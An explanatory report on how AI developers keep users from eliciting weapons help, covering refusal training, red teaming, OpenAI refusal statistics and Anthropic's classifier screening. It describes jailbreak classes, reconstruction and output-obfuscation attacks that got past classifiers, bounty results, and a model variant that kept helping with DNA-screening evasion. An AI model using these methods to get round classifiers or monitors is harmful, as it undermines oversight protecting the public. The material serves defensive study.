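# Preventing users from eliciting dangerous behaviour from AI models: refusal training, AI monitoring and knowledge removal

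## What the commitment asks for

A safety commitment is an AI developer's promise that if a model has a stated dangerous ability, stated protections will be in place before the model is deployed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Suppose a model's interactive advice could give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined actor "would reliably fail" to elicit that advice, and should hold it back until this condition is met.

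Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those want to. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony estimating that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome. The worry is that a model that could stand in for a human expert would give every user such an adviser. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using a model. Karnofsky treats large uplift as a hypothesis, and he grants that tight controls on materials (DNA synthesis, for instance) might keep such weapons out of reach even for someone with excellent advice.

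In 2024 Karnofsky thought that the best models probably fell short of this capability threshold, the level of ability at which the commitment takes effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not exclude that the models would help novices develop weapons. This is a much weaker claim than that the models have the ability to do so. Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in January 2025, and is married to its president. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he wrote that the company had switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and that more than nine months later it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. Some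 companies are therefore already applying the safeguards they promised without having settled whether their models have reached the threshold.

The example also requires the model to be stored so that terrorists are highly unlikely to get hold of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. This is a computer security problem and calls for other methods. Another risk is that a model acts harmfully with no malicious user behind it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists protection against such "rogue" behaviour separately from protection against users, and a developer could succeed at either one while failing at the other.

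### How a model comes to hold the knowledge

A language model can learn about weapons even if its developers never set out to teach it about them. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through a network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network's output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned virology and chemistry from this material, and much of what helps a vaccine researcher would also help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, says that a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something dangerous even after its developer removes openly dangerous documents from the training data.

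Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, some of which are refusals. They then reward it for answers that people prefer, or that another AI model judges to fit a set of written principles, and penalise it for the rest. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and it leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and classify most training of this kind as suppression. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a kind of request it was trained to refuse, and it is useful only if the model still has the relevant knowledge.

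How much a user can do to elicit dangerous behaviour depends on the kind of access they have. In a chat window, a user can type, perhaps upload a file, and read the reply. The developer runs the model and can screen and record both sides of the exchange. An application programming interface (API) lets the user's own software send requests, so the user can automate thousands of attempts, connect the model to other tools, or build it into a product for customers with whom the developer has no direct contact. Some developers also let API users fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Even then, the developer keeps the weights, so every request still passes through computers it controls.

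Developers lose that control once a model's weights can be downloaded. Anyone can run and retrain an open-weight model on their own machines, and its developer can neither watch what they do nor recall the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that retraining on a harmful set of examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can undo the safety training. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky therefore sees a case for a stricter rule, under which nobody releases the weights of a model that has crossed the threshold. He does not endorse the rule, because open models bring large benefits that would have to be weighed against the risk.

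### Three places to intervene

Karnofsky lists three approaches for models that stay on the developer's computers: training the model to refuse, using AI to monitor and report harmful requests, and trying to remove the dangerous capability. They act at different points, and starting from the model and working outwards makes it easier to see what each can contribute.

Knowledge removal means either leaving documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data (data filtering) or changing a finished model so that it no longer has the knowledge (unlearning). If either worked perfectly, a jailbroken model would still lack the knowledge. In 2024, Karnofsky cautioned that finding all the relevant documents is difficult and that losing them might make the model worse at ordinary biology and chemistry. He added that filtering has to be complete before training starts, because repeating a training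 run to take out a few more documents would be very expensive. He described unlearning methods as not yet well established.

Refusal training changes what the model will say. It needs no separate system once the model is running, but jailbreaks can get around it. Training the model to refuse nearly everything would address this and fulfil the commitment, but it would make the model useless to customers. Avoiding over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is therefore part of the problem. Karnofsky describes reliably refusing harmful requests *without* refusing most others as an open problem.

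The rest of the deployed system determines what gets through and what the developer notices. A classifier is a separate model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or disallowed. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal signals instead of its text. Account-level monitoring looks for misuse across a user's conversations over time. When one of these raises an alarm, the developer can block the answer, end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer or, if it is serious enough, report it to the police. These safeguards work only if the developer runs the model, or if whoever runs it wants them on.

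The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards in nearly the same way, under the names capability limitation, behavioural alignment, and detection and intervention. It adds access control (identity checks, tiers of access and staged release) and a looser category of help for outside defenders, such as support for screening DNA orders. Access control is missing from Karnofsky's list but matters to his commitment, because it changes who the users are. A developer might let verified medical researchers discuss pathogens with a less restricted model while keeping the full safeguards for the general public.

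Siddiqui and colleagues classify the methods slightly differently, by whether they apply at the data, learning or system stage of development. They group unlearning with refusal training because both alter the model's weights. That makes sense for an engineer, but for someone judging a promise about elicitation, it seems more important whether anything is left to elicit. Siddiqui and colleagues are cautious about this, citing evidence that knowledge can re-emerge after unlearning. Like the Forum, they recommend using several layers of safeguards at once.

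### Which behaviour, which users, how reliably

Karnofsky's sentence is not specific enough for a developer to build to, because it doesn't say which behaviour users must be unable to elicit, which users (with how much skill and time), or how reliably they must fail. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests advanced models), asks developers for much the same information: the requirement the safeguards must meet, the threat actors considered, and any assumptions.

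The dangerous behaviour in the example is giving advice that provides an actor with a substantial chance of success, which Karnofsky puts, for illustration, at more than 10 percent. Because the commitment concerns such a grave outcome, it sets a fairly lenient standard for the safeguard. Revealing one fact from a virology textbook would not breach it. Nor, probably, would a single successful jailbreak if the model refused the next twenty questions, since a weapons project raises many questions. A universal jailbreak, one strategy that works across most or all harmful requests in a domain, would be far more serious. So would a user getting the same help by breaking the project into smaller steps, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as one way users still sometimes obtain harmful outputs.

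If the promise instead covered any answer on a list of forbidden topics, that single textbook fact would breach it. If it covered every kind of harmful request, the safeguards would look even weaker. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes on other harmful categories. Five hours may or may not be enough for a promise about biological weapons, but ten minutes is plainly not enough for a promise about harm in general.

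The commitment also needs a threshold for "catastrophically". Karnofsky sets none in his paper, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic as a point of reference. In his later *Sketch*, he looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. A chemical attack that killed dozens of people could fall below both figures, in which case a developer using them as its standard would have no duty under this commitment to prevent its model from helping.

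It is not clear which users the safeguards must stop. In the "if" half, Karnofsky describes a malicious actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise, which helps to fix the capability threshold. The "then" half mentions only "a determined actor". Assuming that the two are the same person is probably too generous to the developer, because a novice who wants the weapon may use a jailbreak that a skilled stranger has published. If so, safeguards that defeat the novice's own efforts are not enough, and the developer has to consider the best attack that a novice could plausibly obtain.

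The safeguards a model needs also depend on how powerful its users are. Karnofsky proposes a separate threshold for models able to raise a moderately resourced state weapons programme to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts. At that threshold, he writes, the safeguards might have to withstand concerted, state-supported attempts to jailbreak the model or steal its weights. A deployment that stops the graduate with $50,000 could still fail against a state. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he saw no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed attackers within about two years, and perhaps no plausible way to make models equally resistant to jailbreaks, unless a company paused development or accepted restrictions with a similar effect.

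That leaves "reliably". One could read it as a rate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safeguard stops 999 attempts in every 1,000 and that attempts are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which comes to about 63 percent when *n* is 1,000. For a person with six months and an API account, 1,000 attempts is not many. A low failure rate therefore means little until one knows how many tries the actor gets, which is one reason to care about banning accounts: a ban reduces *n*. (Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure could well be worse.)

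One could also read the commitment as setting a price for jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack that the testers ran, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. A cost of $14,000 is surely enough to stop someone acting on impulse. Karnofsky's actor has $50,000, some of which has to pay for a laboratory, and the result does not settle whether $14,000 would be enough to stop that person.

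### The red-team test

Karnofsky proposes testing the safeguards by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat them. A dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, would look for ways to elicit the dangerous behaviour and certify the safeguards as sufficient only if it found none.

Red-teaming a model's protections differs from testing whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, although both involve elicitation. Threshold testers want the model's best performance, and if they get a poor one they have to ask whether they tried hard enough. A red team tries to get past the protections. It may also fail for lack of effort, but this would benefit the developer, because the failure would look like evidence that the protections work.

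Almost every system would also fail the test if it were read literally. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. But for certain kinds of malicious request, it also found that one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. A pass-or-fail result would record both models as failures and hide this difference, which is what matters if the actor is a novice with limited time.

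It seems more reasonable to give the red team the same three specifications as the developer. The team would try to elicit the stated behaviour, with at least the skill and time of the stated actor, and would report how often it succeeded or what resources it needed. The developer would still have to make a safety case, which is an argument from those findings to a claim about risk. If the red team is less capable than the stated actor, its failure is weak evidence that the actor would fail too. If specialists succeed once after weeks of work, that doesn't show that a novice could do the same, unless the specialists' method is easy to copy. The AI Security Institute also advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly after deployment, because new jailbreaks can defeat protections that were robust enough on the day of release.

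## Refusal training in OpenAI's models, up to GPT-6 Astra

A base model, which has only been pretrained, has no tendency to refuse requests. It continues text, so if the text is a question about growing a pathogen, one likely continuation is an answer. Refusal training makes a refusal more likely. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has changed its method of refusal training at least twice since 2024, and in September 2026 it reported large gains for GPT-6 Astra.

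### How a model learns to refuse

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful and harmless requests, then pair each harmful one with a refusal and each harmless one with a useful reply. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make these sample answers more probable. For a request *x* and a sample answer with tokens (words or parts of words) *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, it raises the sum of log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the request and all earlier tokens in the answer. The model learns to imitate the examples, and the developers hope that it will also refuse harmful requests that match none of them exactly.

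Imitation covers only the answers that somebody has written. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and an algorithm reinforces the better ones. When the feedback comes from humans, people compare two answers to the same request, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), where *r* is the reward model's score. The algorithm then shifts the main model towards high-scoring answers, normally with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. With AI feedback, another model compares the answers, which is much cheaper than paying people to read thousands of answers on topics such as weapons.

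Both stages need harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If every training example that mentions a virus ends in a refusal, the model can do well in training by refusing anything that mentions a virus, and it then refuses a nurse who asks about vaccine storage. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same problem arising later, when developers patch newly found jailbreaks and the model becomes too cautious about ordinary medical questions.

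### Reasoning from a policy, and judging the answer

A model trained only on examples and preferences has to infer which requests to refuse from many individual judgements, without being shown the rules behind them. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) taught the rules themselves to OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

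The team first showed a model a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and had it reason about how the policy applied. A second model, which also had the policy, graded the results, and the team kept the good ones. They then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the policy and reason from it without being shown the text. Next came reinforcement learning, with a grader that could see the policy and the answer but not the reasoning, since rewarding good-looking reasoning might teach a model to produce reasoning that looks good but means little. Guan and colleagues reported that the resulting models resisted jailbreaks better and also refused fewer harmless requests, two goals that developers usually have to trade off against each other.

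The model still mostly chose between complying with a request and refusing it. That works badly for dual-use questions, where a student and an attacker may type the same words. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead judged the model's answer. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. To illustrate with invented scores, a detailed and dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous specifics might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5, and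 Yuan and colleagues found that it made answers safer, especially on dual-use prompts, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the model more helpful.

This seems closer to what a safety commitment needs, since the commitment is about what users obtain, not whether the model refuses. It also makes scores harder to interpret. An answer that OpenAI now reports as "safe" may be a flat refusal or a partial reply that a grader considered harmless, so the result depends on how much detail the grader allowed.

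### What OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra

*Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI posted two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test as a fixed set of adversarial prompts written by attacker models that were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. One of the attackers was GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming model. The testers ran Astra without classifiers or other production safeguards and measured the proportion of attacks in which it gave no unsafe assistance. The 95 percent confidence interval for that proportion is 88.4 to 94.4 percent, and its width suggests that the test used between 300 and 400 prompts.

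The attackers were targeting older models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that the older models' scores do not represent performance on real traffic. The increase from 59 to 91.5 percent therefore probably overstates how much harder Astra is to jailbreak with attacks designed for it.

Half the prompts in the set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI gives only the combined refusal rate of 91.5 percent, but Astra must have refused at least 83 percent of that half, even if it refused every prompt in the other half. So the training did more than teach Astra to recognise the attackers it had trained on.

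OpenAI has disclosed little about how it achieved this. It credits "new training techniques" without describing them in detail. According to the system card, these include adversarial training, in which a model trains against simulated attacks, and OpenAI concentrated on refusal and over-refusal boundaries that had been weak in earlier models. The card doesn't specify what is new, how much attack data the training used or how much each part contributed. Outsiders can see that the score rose on this test, but they have little basis for predicting how Astra would fare against a kind of attack that the training didn't cover.

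The biology results are more striking than the cyber results. They come from three sources: jailbreak prompts of the kind just described, a separate OpenAI test that mixes synthetic, red-team and production prompts, and BioTIER, a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. For BioTIER, the testers ran each model with safeguards on, while the other rows show results for the model by itself.

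| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology jailbreaks refused, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology jailbreaks refused, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Biology prompts answered safely, severe | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Biology prompts answered safely, dual-use | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biology prompts not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| BioTIER: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
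| BioTIER: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

The same version of GPT-5.6 Sol thus gave safe answers to 94 percent of severe biology prompts but resisted only 10 percent of severe biology jailbreaks. Refusal rates depend heavily on who wrote the prompts, so a rate means little without a description of the test set.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as a Pareto improvement, meaning that it handles unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones. That may be true overall, but in biology Astra does refuse more harmless requests. Over-refusal doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 percent on OpenAI's own test, which OpenAI calls a slight regression, and rose from about 1 to 4.7 percent on BioTIER. This could be a reasonable trade for cutting unsafe answers to severe prompts from 5.7 to 0.2 percent, but the extra refusals affect biologists, who have the most to gain from the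 model.

On BioTIER, Astra with safeguards on still answered about 17 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. OpenAI's figure was 0.2 percent, presumably partly because it used different prompts and has a different view of which requests a model should refuse. SecureBio noted when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol that non-refusals vary a good deal in how risky they are, so the 17 percent is not a count of dangerous answers.

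A model may also have a high refusal rate because it refuses too much. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, refused 87.5 percent of the cyber jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8 percent. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the refusals that went missing

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that refusal behaviour can almost disappear between versions. One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help get around the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, even with OpenAI's biological classifiers off. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1 percent under the same conditions.

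In some cases this variant replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. This reduces the direct risk, and a grader who looks only at the content of the answer might accept it. But SecureBio pointed out that the same help could also apply to harmful inputs. This is a problem for any training method that rewards partial answers.

SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. The updated variant refused all the requests with the classifiers off. Every variant with production safeguards had already refused them, so users of the released product were probably never exposed to the problem. Until the update, however, refusals on this task depended almost entirely on the classifiers, and SecureBio notes that a jailbreak might bypass classifiers and that OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. OpenAI's outside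 testers caught the gap, which a developer would have missed if it had assumed that the new model inherited the old one's refusals.

### Ten attempts

If a user makes ten independent attempts under the cyber test's conditions, Astra refuses all ten with probability 0.915^10, or about 41 percent. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, the probability is 0.59^10, or 0.5 percent. Astra is a large improvement, but the user still gets through more often than not. Raising a number to the tenth power magnifies small differences, so the confidence interval around the 41 percent runs from 29 to 56 percent. The user would need about 12 attempts on average to get one unsafe answer from Astra, compared with two or three from GPT-5.6 Sol.

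The dependence between real attempts can push the result in either direction.

All ten attempts are more likely to be refused if one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together. The 91.5 percent refusal rate is an average over many prompts, some of which may work nearly every time while others never do. In the extreme case, 8.5 percent of users have a method that always works and the rest have methods that never work. Then 91.5 percent of users would be refused all ten times, rather than the 41 percent expected if attempts were independent. Weaker correlations give figures in between. (If the refusal rate *q* differs between users, the average of *q*^10 is at least as large as the tenth power of the average *q*.) A novice who keeps rewording one bad idea is probably closer to the extreme case than to independence.

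Astra is less likely to refuse all ten attempts if users learn from their failures. If a user's chance of success starts at 8.5 percent and rises by three percentage points after each refusal (a rate invented for illustration), the chance that Astra refuses all ten drops from 41 percent to about 8 percent. A fixed set of prompts cannot measure this effect, because the prompts don't change with the model's responses. With a published jailbreak, even the first attempt may well succeed.

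OpenAI has a second test that deals with part of the problem. Attackers converse with the model and change their approach over several turns in response to its answers. Given *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had held out of training and describes as quite different from those it had trained on. This test seems a much better measure for a safety commitment than the headline rate, because it accounts for the number of attempts and lets the attacker adapt. The result still depends on how good the attackers are. GPT-Red and related attackers may be more skilled than the novice in Karnofsky's example and less inventive than the best human red-teamers.

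### What refusal leaves in place

A model can refuse questions on a subject and still know a good deal about it. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on a test of practical virology, not counting the questions it refused, against an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. To see what these models can do, OpenAI and SecureBio also test versions that lack the biological safeguards and answer freely.

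This also makes it harder to tell whether a model has reached the capability threshold. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge involved in making a biological weapon. It reports a score of 63 percent, or 90 percent if every refusal and partial answer counts as correct. Experts score 80 percent, so whether Astra is above or below them depends on what it would have said to the roughly 16 questions it did not fully answer. Refusal training makes the model look weaker than it is, so developers need a version without refusals for tests of this kind.

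Another weakness is that refusal training appears to affect mainly the opening of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared open-weight chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed sharply over the first few tokens and very little after that. The team then gave base models, which had no refusal training, the opening words of a refusal. The base models mostly carried on refusing and looked nearly as safe as the trained ones. Once an answer has got past its opening without a refusal, the training does little to stop it, and Qi and colleagues argue that several known kinds of jailbreak succeed for this reason.

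Their remedy was to train on answers that start badly and then break off into a refusal, so that the model can recover partway through. Models trained this way resisted several kinds of attack better and lost little of their usefulness. The original finding comes from fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so it may not apply to Astra. A model that works through a policy before answering has at least one more chance to detect a problem. But the model also generates its reasoning token by token, so the reasoning can probably go wrong early and stay wrong too.

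The same finding helps to explain why retraining undoes refusals so easily. If most of the protection depends on the first few tokens, a little further training is enough to weaken it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that even ordinary, harmless training data can weaken refusals, though less than harmful data does. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that refusals survived better when they limited how much retraining could change the opening tokens. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API can impose this limit. It can also, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, screen customers and their training data, and compare the model's safety before and after fine-tuning. These measures don't protect an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it without them.

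A user may also never ask for anything that looks harmful. In its account of cyber threats, OpenAI notes that people can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow. They can also split the steps between different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not could together complete tasks that neither managed alone. Better refusals offer little defence against this, because each request deserves an answer when considered on its own. Safe completions might make the problem somewhat worse by supplying useful fragments where an older model would have refused outright. The natural response is to use monitoring to examine more than one request at a time.

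Strictness has its own cost, which is easiest to see in cybersecurity. Defenders often write a proof-of-concept exploit, code which demonstrates that a flaw is real, in order to decide what to fix first. Attackers want the same code. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of such tasks, down from 5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With Daybreak Blue, the access that OpenAI gives to verified defenders, it completed 92 percent. So the model can do the work and nearly always declines to do it for the general public. Whether this counts as over-refusal depends on who is asking, which the model usually has no means of checking. OpenAI said before the release that it expected more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately intends. Better training can reduce the errors on requests whose purpose is clear from the text, but where the text is identical, only information about the user can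 separate the two cases. (OpenAI applies this in the other direction as well, with stricter refusals for accounts it considers higher-risk.)

### How high a score would have to be

A refusal score can more easily show that a safeguard is inadequate than that it is adequate. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8 percent of high-risk biology jailbreaks, so its refusals clearly could not guarantee that users would get no help with biological weapons, and OpenAI was relying on its other layers of protection. Astra's score of 97.3 percent does not show that its refusals can guarantee this, because the test prompts were aimed at older models and an attacker can try more than once.

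The size of the test also limits what it can show. To have a 95 percent chance of refusing all of 100 independent attempts, a model would need a refusal rate of 99.95 percent. Even if it refused all 400 prompts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.75 percent by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed slightly more often than not. To support a refusal rate of 99.95 percent, the developer would need around 6,000 prompts without a failure, and those prompts would have to resemble what the actor would really try.

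That standard may be too demanding for a weapons project, which needs many answers, and OpenAI is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer. Suppose the project needs 20 answers, and each attempt independently has a 98.2 percent chance of being refused, Astra's rate for severe biology jailbreaks. Collecting the answers would take about 1,100 tries and give OpenAI more than a thousand refusals to notice. But if the first prompt that works also works for every later question, the project would take about 75 tries, with some 55 refusals, all before the first success. The published refusal rate would be 98.2 percent in both cases.

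## Classifiers that screen each exchange with Claude

Refusal training relies on the model under attack to refuse. Anthropic also screens exchanges with its Claude models using classifiers that can block both requests and answers, so a jailbreak has to get past more than one system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version. Anthropic wanted such classifiers for its ASL-3 deployment standard, which calls for measures "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

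Sharma and colleagues designed the system to defend against universal jailbreaks, the kind that would help a novice. A novice cannot check whether an answer is right, and so needs answers that are reliable as well as specific.

### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" in the name is a list of plain-language rules defining which content is allowed and which is disallowed. In the chemical weapons version, allowed topics include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while disallowed topics include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. As in refusal training, the harmless examples are meant to keep the system from blocking the whole subject.

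To turn the rules into training data, the team had a model without refusal training write requests in every category, then write harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The team made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also had a model invent new attacks, and added ordinary questions collected from contractors. Anthropic can therefore cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data, without waiting for real people to make dangerous requests.

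The team fine-tuned two language models as classifiers. The input classifier labels the whole request before Claude's answer reaches the user. It also learned to block requests that try to set up a secret code, since a classifier that sees only the answer might not be able to interpret an answer in code.

The output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In training, every position in an answer has the same label as the complete answer. If *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens, the main part of the training loss is the sum over *t* of −[*y* log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)]. During training, the team gradually replaced *p*ₜ with the highest estimate so far, to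 match the system in use, where a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer.

Refusal training seems to act mainly on the opening words of an answer. The output classifier helps make up for this weakness by scoring every token, so it can still flag harmful text after a jailbreak has gotten Claude to start complying.

### The prototype, and the system people could use

For the first large test, the team set the prototype's thresholds so strictly that it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unsuitable for customers. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. The reward was up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten CBRN questions. From usage logs, the team estimated that participants spent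 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the total is usually given as "over 3,000 hours".

A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across several reports.

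The participants extracted some harmful information, and the result depends a good deal on the choice of questions. Only four reports got an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. Since a universal jailbreak had to answer all ten, one well-defended question could keep everyone from winning the prize. Sharma and colleagues advise testers to pick questions that a malicious actor would really need answered. They also think the best reports did more to exploit the grading than to defeat the classifiers, because their very long answers picked up points through volume. If so, those answers were less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

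One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. The team traced it to a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response, and did not count it against the classifiers. That is a fair way to judge the classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the answers.

The version meant for real use had classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, a longer list of allowed content and recalibrated thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, 86 percent of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude without the classifiers, and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the model took 23.7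 percent more computation.

The two tests covered different systems. The one that survived 3,000 hours of attack refused 44 percent of traffic. The one that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points faced only automated attacks, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the full CBRN rules, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74 percent.

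The 86 percent comes from a set rich in effective attacks, because the team had kept only prompts that worked on a model without refusal training. On a random sample of prompts from the bounty programme, a model without refusal training let through 16 percent, and Claude with its ordinary refusal training let through about 14 percent. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 percent. The classifiers made a large difference on both sets, and on the bounty prompts their effect was many times that of refusal training.

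In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over about 3,700 hours, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Four people got it to answer all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

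Anthropic says the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Both points are reasonable, but thousands of hours of earlier testing without a universal jailbreak had not predicted that one would be found within seven days, though against a less strict system.

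### Reading the request and the answer together

In further testing, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that got past the classifiers. Reconstruction attacks break harmful content into pieces that look harmless. Output obfuscation disguises the answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only alongside the request. Both exploit the first system's use of separate input and output classifiers, neither of which processes the request and the answer together.

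Attacks that rely on disguise make the model less capable. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent. Because the two losses differed so much, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce performance less.

In their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, they replace the pair with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request, then evaluates the answer in the context of the request as Claude produces it. The single classifier roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious jailbreaks, but used 50 percent more computation than the pair.

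To reduce computation, the team split the screening into two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. Because the first stage only triggers a second check, the small classifier can raise many false alarms without users noticing.

The last change was to replace the small classifier with an activation probe. As Claude processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times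 as many.

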